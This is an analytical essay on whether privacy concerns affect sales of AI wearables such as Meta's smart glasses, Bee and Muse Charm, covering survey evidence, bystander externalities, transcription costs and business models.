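The timing fits a privacy effect, but there are other good explanations. Some buyers may have been waiting for Meta's third-generation Ray-Bans, introduced in late September, or for Google's glasses, which were planned for launch by the end of the year. Meta's cheaper line, released in June and starting at $299, may also have drawn customers away from Ray-Ban. Doubling sales is also harder after a year of high sales.

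Investors have worried about privacy too. EssilorLuxottica's market value had nearly halved from its record of €149 billion a year earlier. Analysts told Reuters that the slump began with concerns about how the company was run and about its smart glasses, particularly over privacy and sales expectations. But a share price reflects investors' expectations, which can be wrong. Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins, privacy fears challenge tech’s next big* (2026) likewise says only that privacy fears "could slow adoption".

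A low price can overcome a lot of unease about privacy. *Australia just set a horrific example for creep behavior with low-cost smartglasses* (Sood, 2026) reports that Kmart's budget camera glasses were "flying off shelves" in Australia in August 2026 while reviving the debate over surveillance. The surveys would lead us to expect this if price is the biggest barrier.

Smart glasses are still much less common than smartwatches. *Just under half of adults under 50 have a smartwatch* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 37% of US adults had one in February 2026. Security.org estimates that about 5%, or 13.4 million people, own camera glasses. Even that looks too high, since the 7 million and 3.4 million pairs in the table total only 10.4 million worldwide, and earlier models and other brands would have to make up the rest. Apart from privacy, watches also have the advantage of having been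 on sale for much longer than glasses.

### What owners do afterwards

Sales figures can miss people who buy smart glasses and then find them too awkward to wear. The best evidence on this comes from Security.org's survey, which included 103 owners. Of these, 36% had disabled a feature for privacy reasons, and 20% had drawn a negative reaction while wearing the glasses in public. Because the sample is so small, the true share of owners who have had a negative reaction could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28%.

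Disabling a feature is a sign of concern, but it can also let someone keep using the product. A wearer who turns off the assistant still has a camera and headphones. Similarly, one rude remark doesn't necessarily make someone leave their glasses at home.

Other evidence suggests that many owners use their glasses a lot. More than 70% of smart glasses users in the Qualcomm survey said they often used AI in daily life. One man told Bruna he was frustrated when he forgot his glasses on a beach walk, because his phone was a disappointing substitute. But Bruna recruited mainly through online groups devoted to the glasses, and people who have stopped using them are unlikely to be in those groups.

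Return rates would be more informative than sales totals, especially if shops recorded the reasons for returns. Without those reasons, someone could wrongly blame privacy for most of the Humane AI Pin's returns. Sales totals can understate the effect of privacy concerns because they still include the rings that Oura's customers threw away in protest.

### How sales and objections can rise together

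Suppose that 5 in every 100 adults own smart glasses, 70 others object to them, and the remaining 25 do neither. Ownership could rise to 30 in 100 without any objector changing their mind. As it rose, the objectors would have more occasions to be annoyed by the glasses.

Buyers and objectors seem to be somewhat different groups. In Security.org's survey, men were more likely than women to own the glasses, while 78% of women and 65% of men worried about secret recording. Men also made up 65% of the Americans YouGov found considering a purchase. But the division isn't complete. Most men were worried too, and among unlikely buyers, the youngest adults were the most likely to give privacy as a reason, even though young people are usually keen on gadgets.

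Fast early growth in smart glasses sales is weak evidence that privacy won't matter later, because the first several million customers are mostly people who don't mind the camera, or mind it less than they like the product. A company that wants to sell glasses to everyone eventually has to persuade people who object to the camera as well.

Bystanders also bear a cost that the price of the glasses doesn't include, which economists call an externality. Someone who would pay up to $400 for a $299 pair gains $101 by buying it. If bystanders appear 40 times a day in the images the wearer sends to the assistant, at an assumed cost of one cent per appearance, they lose $146 in the first year, more than the wearer gained. The sale still goes ahead because bystanders have no say in it.

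If the loss is a tenth of a cent per appearance, the yearly total falls below $15 and the purchase looks worthwhile overall. The argument therefore depends on the loss per appearance, which is very hard to measure. An average also hides the worst cases, such as a woman filmed in a changing room, who can lose a great deal even though most people in the background lose nothing. Some bystanders benefit, for example when a wearer's video helps the victim of an assault.

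Always-on wearables may make people less free in public. The EDPB warns that people who might be recorded may "suppress spontaneity" and conform more. In Security.org's survey, only 8% of US adults said smart glasses had changed how they behave in public, though that is more than the 5% who own the glasses. The share rose to 15% among those under 30. Changes included dressing more conservatively and wearing masks in crowds.

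Bystanders who object to smart glasses can cause the wearer discomfort by staring, complaining or asking them to take the glasses off. People who would never buy the product can therefore reduce its sales. This worked against Google Glass, which everyone could recognize. It works less well against glasses that look like any other Ray-Bans, because people can't complain to a wearer they haven't noticed. Inconspicuous glasses may therefore sell better partly because strangers bear more of the harm to privacy.

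### How to measure the effect

To find out whether privacy concerns reduce sales, researchers would have to estimate how many smart glasses people would have bought without those concerns. The usual method is to compare how sales changed after a privacy scandal in a place where it got a lot of attention and in a similar place where it got little.

| Assumed weekly sales | Before the scandal | After the scandal |
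|---|---|---|
| Country with heavy coverage | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Country with little coverage | 1,000 | 1,400 |

If sales in the first country would otherwise have grown as they did in the second, the scandal reduced them by 350 a week, or a quarter. Sales still rose by 5%, so the company could truthfully say that customers kept buying. The estimate of lost sales, called a difference-in-differences estimate, assumes that the two countries would have followed the same trend without the scandal. It would be too low if the scandal also deterred some buyers in the second country.

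The Swedish investigation would be a good candidate, since coverage was probably heaviest in Sweden. The Dutch regulator's advice in November 2026 is another, but a researcher would have to account for the decision by the optician chain Hans Anders to stop selling the glasses. Fewer people buy a product when fewer shops stock it, whether or not they care about privacy.

Sales comparisons between countries with different laws are hard to interpret. Europeans and Americans pay different prices and get AI features at different times, so a gap in sales could have many causes. A change of law within one country would be more useful. Norway's government announced on 5 October that it would propose a temporary ban on smart glasses in selected places, including parks, beaches, schools and museums. If parliament passes it, researchers could compare sales in Norway with those in Sweden. But they would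 mostly be measuring the effect of the ban, which would make the glasses less useful even to people with no privacy concerns.

None of the surveys or sales reports above makes such a comparison. EssilorLuxottica's headline figures are quarterly and combine AI glasses with hearing devices, so they are too coarse to show a few weeks of weak sales in one country. Meta and the large optical chains presumably have weekly sales by country and could do the analysis quickly, but they have little reason to publish a result that might worry investors.

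Researchers could test whether privacy concerns reduce adoption without using companies' data. They could offer several thousand people a real discount on smart glasses, first showing a randomly chosen half an accurate account of who may review the footage. The difference in purchases between the two groups would show how much that information matters to customers. To study social pressure, researchers could lend glasses to volunteers and record how often each person wore them over several months, in places with and without signs asking people not to film.

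## How privacy concerns change products and business models

Privacy concerns have more clearly affected what companies build than how much they sell. Meta, whose camera glasses have drawn the strongest backlash, now also sells a pair without a camera. Other makers have added a button or moved part of the AI onto the phone. How far a company will go to address privacy concerns depends partly on how it makes money, because some companies benefit from keeping user data while others only pay to store it.

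### Four ways to earn money from a wearable

| Source of income | Current example | Data the maker has reason to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on the device | Apple Watch | Little, since storage costs money and brings in none |
| Subscription | Bee, at $11.99 a month for unlimited storage | The customer's archive, for as long as they pay |
| Business customers | Oura, whose largest is the US Department of Defense | Whatever the contract requires |
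| Advertising or AI training | Meta's glasses | As much as customers and the law allow |

A subscription company wants a long archive because customers with two years of searchable notes will hesitate to cancel. But it doesn't need to read the notes, so it can encrypt them and still earn the same fee.

Advertising and AI training need different data. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose their ads in most countries, though not in the EU or the UK. If someone asks the assistant about hiking boots, Meta only has to store the topic to show them an ad for boots. Meta wants the recording or picture itself for training.

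Most companies combine several of these revenue sources. Meta sells glasses and a subscription called Meta One. The subscription includes Hearing Enhancement, which amplifies the voice of the person in front of the wearer and costs nonsubscribers $149, according to Android Central's *Meta has over 100 different AI glasses styles*. The glasses play the sound back immediately, so Meta can charge for this feature without storing anyone's speech.

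Meta can't yet rely on hardware profits. Reality Labs, its division for glasses and headsets, reportedly lost $19 billion in 2025, according to Digital Trends' *After smart glasses, Meta apparently wants you to wear its all-listening AI*. That is about $2,700 for each of the 7 million AI glasses EssilorLuxottica sold that year. The division's spending also covers virtual reality headsets and long-term research, so $2,700 isn't the loss on each pair, but no plausible markup on the glasses would cover that amount.

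Meta has also been cutting prices. Its own-brand glasses launched at $299 with the same camera, microphone and battery specifications as the second-generation Ray-Ban Metas, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches its own smart glasses brand at $299*. By September the cheapest new model cost $249. Unless the parts have become cheaper too, Meta earns less on each pair and has more reason to look for income after the sale.

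### What it costs to transcribe a working day

In 2023, OpenAI began charging developers $0.006 a minute to use its Whisper transcription model. In 2025 it added a smaller model at about half that price. A device that sends eight hours of sound to the cloud every day would send 14,400 minutes in 30 days, which would cost about $86 to transcribe at the first price and about $43 at the second.

| What the company transcribes | Minutes a month | At $0.006 | At $0.003 |
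|---|---|---|---|
| All eight hours | 14,400 | $86.40 | $43.20 |
| Only three hours a day in which someone is speaking | 5,400 | $32.40 | $16.20 |
| Half an hour a day, started with a button | 900 | $5.40 | $2.70 |

Bee's $11.99 subscription would cover only the cost in the last row. To transcribe all eight hours for that fee, a company would have to pay less than $0.0009 a minute, or about 5 cents an hour.

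Amazon's costs for Bee are probably well below these list prices, because it runs its own models and prices tend to fall. The example fits a startup that pays an outside provider, especially for customers who don't subscribe. At $16.20 a month, transcription would cost more than the $75 price of a Bee wristband in less than five months.

If the phone does the transcription, the company pays nothing per minute and the audio never reaches its servers, so this saves money and protects privacy. Processing the resulting text on the phone would also protect privacy, but it would save the company little money. Three hours of speech a day comes to about 810,000 words a month, or roughly 1.1 million tokens, the pieces of words that language models work with. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a cloud model could read a month's text for about $1.10.

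A company that only wants to cut costs will therefore transcribe on the phone and summarize in the cloud. Siri Recap divides the work the same way, but Apple adds protections that cost alone wouldn't justify. Without such protections, the company's servers would still receive nearly everything people said.

On-device processing shortens battery life. If a phone draws an extra 3 watts while transcribing and works ten times faster than people talk, three hours of speech would take 18 minutes and use 0.9 watt-hours, about 6% of a typical 15 watt-hour battery. The same work would drain most of a 1 watt-hour battery in a pair of glasses. For glasses and pendants, "on-device" therefore usually means on the phone, and the wearable still uses power to send the audio there.

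Running a model on a phone can also reduce quality, because the model has to fit in memory alongside everything else, and smaller models generally make more mistakes with noise, accents and overlapping speech. Older phones may not be able to run one at all. Apple can limit Siri Recap to recent iPhones, but a startup that did the same would turn away many of its potential customers.

### Glasses without a camera

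Meta announced the camera-free Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses at its annual Connect conference on 23 September 2026 and began selling them on 13 October. The glasses weigh 43 grams, compared with 51.5 to 53.8 grams for the camera models, and play sound for 12 hours on a charge (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag*). They start at $349, $100 less than the third-generation Ray-Ban Metas with a camera (Quintet, 2026, *Meta Debuts New Ray-Ban AI Glasses With Canadian Pricing*).

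Meta explained that people mainly use the audio on their camera glasses. Android Central thought the company was clearly also responding to its privacy problems. Both explanations are plausible, and Meta has an obvious reason to prefer the first in public because it sells millions of cameras.

Early reviews were favorable. *Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses review* (Bell, 2026) praised the normal look, the sound and much better battery life. In Tom's Guide's *I've been testing Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses for 72 hours*, the reviewer wasn't impressed at first but came to think that dropping the camera was "the absolute right call".

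Good sales wouldn't prove that buyers want privacy, since the glasses are also cheaper and lighter. EssilorLuxottica's latest figures end two weeks before the glasses went on sale, so they don't show how well the glasses are selling. Amazon has sold audio-only glasses, the Echo Frames, since 2020, but they never became nearly as popular as Meta's camera glasses, which suggests that leaving out the camera isn't enough to make glasses sell well.

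Leaving out the camera protects bystanders less than it might seem to. These glasses still have microphones, and a friend's voice can end up in a request to Meta AI. They are also hard to tell from the camera models. Android Central's reviewer thought one of the two styles, the Burbank, looked much like the Wayfarer. Bystanders may therefore suspect that the audio-only glasses have a camera, and someone wearing a camera model can claim that theirs doesn't.

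Meta also launched new camera glasses at the same event, with the "same privacy controls" as before, according to Tom's Guide's *Ray-Ban Meta (gen 3) smart glasses*. Buyers who dislike the camera now have an alternative, but it helps people who don't want to be filmed by strangers only if those strangers choose it.

### Recorders with a button

A device that records only when the wearer presses a button records less, which lowers costs and saves battery. The Pebble Index 01 ring is an extreme case. When Core Devices announced it in December 2025, the company said the battery would last for 12 to 15 hours of recording in total and couldn't be recharged. That would last about two years for a wearer who records 15 five-second notes a day, but only one day if the ring recorded all day. The phone turns the notes into text, so the ring works without a subscription.

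Plaud's recorders also start when the user presses them. In 2025 the company included 300 minutes of transcription a month without a subscription, which would cost $1.80 at OpenAI's 2023 price. Plaud charged for additional minutes, so its income rose with use, but it could afford to serve people who never subscribed.

Meta's Muse Charm, which went on sale on 3 December 2026 for $299, also has a button. Pressing it activates Muse, Meta's AI agent, according to the MacRumors report quoted in Tsai's *Muse Charm* (2026). GadgetBond's *Meta launches Muse Charm, a $299 pocket AI companion* (2026) lists two cameras, a 5G connection and up to 24 hours of battery life. The device resembles the Humane AI Pin, but it costs less than half as much and Meta's AI is two years newer.

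How much the button protects people depends on how long the device records after it is pressed. Meta advertises the Charm as a notetaker, and a note-taking session can last as long as a meeting, so someone who arrives ten minutes late won't have seen the wearer press the button. A button still gives the people who were there at the start a better chance to object than continuous listening does.

There is little evidence yet on whether customers prefer a button, as the Charm has only just gone on sale. The evidence so far shows only that makers keep choosing one. Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) describes pins, rings and voice recorders that clip magnetically to a phone among the designs companies are trying to get past privacy concerns.

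### Versions for work

Some makers are gaining ground faster with businesses than with consumers, according to Reuters, which interviewed nearly a dozen executives, analysts and legal experts. Much of the reason is that a recorder can save an employer more money than the service costs. If a worker costs $40 an hour and a recorder saves 15 minutes of note-taking a day, the employer saves $200 over 20 working days. Transcribing eight hours on each of those days would cost $57.60 even at OpenAI's 2023 price. The employer can therefore pay the full cost of the service, and the maker doesn't need to earn anything from the recordings.

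Businesses can also negotiate. A bank that buys 5,000 recorders can refuse to sign unless the maker promises not to train AI on recordings of its meetings, whereas a person buying one recorder has to accept the standard terms. In Europe, employers can't use the household exemption in data protection law, so they also have a legal reason to care where the recordings go.

Digital Trends reports that Meta is preparing a subscription called "Wearables for Work". In October 2025 Amazon announced camera glasses for its delivery drivers, which show walking directions and photograph packages as proof of delivery. Because Amazon makes the glasses for its own business, it can recover their cost through faster deliveries.

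Workplace versions only partly solve the problem of consent. A warehouse can tell everyone inside about the cameras, but a delivery driver wears one to people's front doors. Workers may also find it harder to refuse a device than customers would. A salesperson whose employer transcribes every client meeting has probably agreed in writing, but perhaps only because the job required it. Notes that help the salesperson remember a client's request also let a manager check how the salesperson handled it.

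### What the large companies are planning

Reports about unreleased devices are often wrong about dates and sometimes about whether the product will exist, so the table separates them from announcements.

| Device or service | Status in early December 2026 | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Charm | On sale | Voice and images after a button press |
| Meta's pendant | Reported | Conversations, all day |
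| Samsung's glasses with Google's software | Announced | Photos, video and voice |
| OpenAI's speaker | Reported for early 2027 | Its surroundings, through a camera and presumably microphones |
| OpenAI's glasses | Reportedly under consideration | Unknown |
| Amazon's new Bee devices | On sale | Conversations, all day |
| Amazon's glasses for consumers | Reported in 2025 | Reportedly images and sound |

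The Information reported that Meta planned to begin testing the pendant within a year, according to Digital Trends. Meta owns Limitless, so it has the technology. The Muse Charm may be the result of that plan or a separate product. If Meta releases the pendant as well, it will have to explain why people should accept a device that listens all day from the company whose glasses have caused the most trouble.

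Samsung has described its safeguards in more detail than most companies. Its glasses have one light facing bystanders and another facing the wearer, and they stop recording when the wearer takes them off, according to Simons (2026), in *Here's how Samsung's smart glasses will keep perverts away (hopefully)*. Stopping the recording on removal would address cases like the bedside clip that reached Kenya, and wearers would lose little, because hardly anyone wants to record with glasses they have taken off.

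Jay Kim, who helps run Samsung's mobile division, told Reuters that the winning designs would make interaction "more natural, useful and trusted". But Samsung controls only part of what people have to trust. Samsung's glasses run Android XR, Google's operating system for headsets and glasses, and Google earns most of its money from advertising. A bright light on the glasses would warn bystanders that the camera is on, but it wouldn't limit what happens to a picture the wearer sends to Google's assistant. Farooqui (2026), in *Samsung's smartglasses promise privacy, but won't escape this legal minefield*, doubts that the safeguards will spare Samsung the legal problems other makers have had.

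OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a smart speaker with a camera, not a wearable. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) cites a report that the speaker will learn about its users and their surroundings, and that the company is also considering glasses. Later reports say the speaker will have a battery and cost more than $300 (Constantin, *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, 2026; TechSpot, *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker*). A speaker at home wouldn't record strangers on a train, though it could record every guest. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this influenced the decision to start with a speaker.

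Amazon has gone furthest of these companies with all-day listening, through Bee. Its earlier smart frames were audio-only, but it evidently isn't avoiding cameras. The Information reported in September 2025 that Amazon was also developing consumer glasses with a camera and a display, for release in late 2026 or early 2027.

### Whether privacy can sell a device

Some people will pay for privacy from other people's smart glasses. AntiZuck Smart Glasses Scanner, a $2.99 iPhone app that warns of smart glasses nearby, reached third place among paid apps in the US App Store, according to Digital Trends, though a chart position doesn't show how many people bought it. The app also looks for Echo Frames, which can't film anyone. Makers of glasses can't sell this kind of privacy to bystanders, who don't choose which pair a stranger wears.

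The main difficulty with privacy as a selling point is that wearers have to pay for features that protect bystanders. Apple avoids this problem when it advertises that nobody at the company reads a customer's summaries, because the customer benefits. Some wearers will pay to protect bystanders, out of decency or to avoid awkward conversations. But a feature only prevents awkward conversations if other people can see the difference, so Meta might sell more audio glasses if they looked less like its camera glasses.

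Privacy features sell more easily when they also bring other benefits buyers want. Removing the camera made the glasses lighter, and using a button to activate a device extends its battery life. Humane's privacy chip and warning light brought no such benefits, and the Pin failed despite them.

Privacy measures limit some features. Glasses without a camera can't read a menu to a blind person, and Siri Recap summarizes television shows partly because Apple won't store the wearer's voiceprint. No design can fully remove these losses, because the features need the data that the privacy measures leave out.

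Many privacy measures don't make the device any worse for the wearer. Smart glasses can answer a question about a picture just as well if the company deletes the picture afterward, keeps contractors from seeing it, and ends the session when the wearer takes the glasses off. So a company that resists these measures probably wants to use the data later.

### Whether data companies face a harder choice

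Deciding whether to delete recordings is harder for companies that want them for training than for companies that make their money from hardware. Apple could delete a day of sound without losing anything it could have sold, but if Meta deleted a million pictures of kitchens and street signs, it would lose examples that could improve its assistant, while competitors might keep theirs. Meta also faces legal pressure because European regulators doubt that it can justify any training on footage of strangers.

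The money at stake may be smaller than it seems, however. If Meta paid volunteers $20 an hour to record a million hours of footage, it would spend $20 million, about 0.1% of what Reality Labs reportedly lost in 2025. Labeling would cost extra, but Meta has to pay for that whoever records the footage.

Volunteers who are paid to record footage know that it is for a company, so they will avoid some situations and overdo others, and they won't ask the odd questions that customers ask. Meta could fill part of that gap by offering customers a discount for sharing their requests, as long as the phone first blurred anyone else in view. It would get fewer recordings than it does by collecting them by default, and some would be less useful. Meta has enough money to work around these limits, but a startup with a few million dollars might have to choose between using customers' recordings and making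 a worse product.

Hardware companies don't escape the problem entirely, because they need good models too. Samsung, for example, gets much of its AI from Google. A company can also move from one group to the other, as Amazon is doing with Bee. If Bee's encryption works as Amazon describes, the company can suggest products based on a conversation without being able to read it. But if a customer talks about a pregnancy at dinner and then buys a pram that Bee suggests, Amazon learns about the baby from the order.
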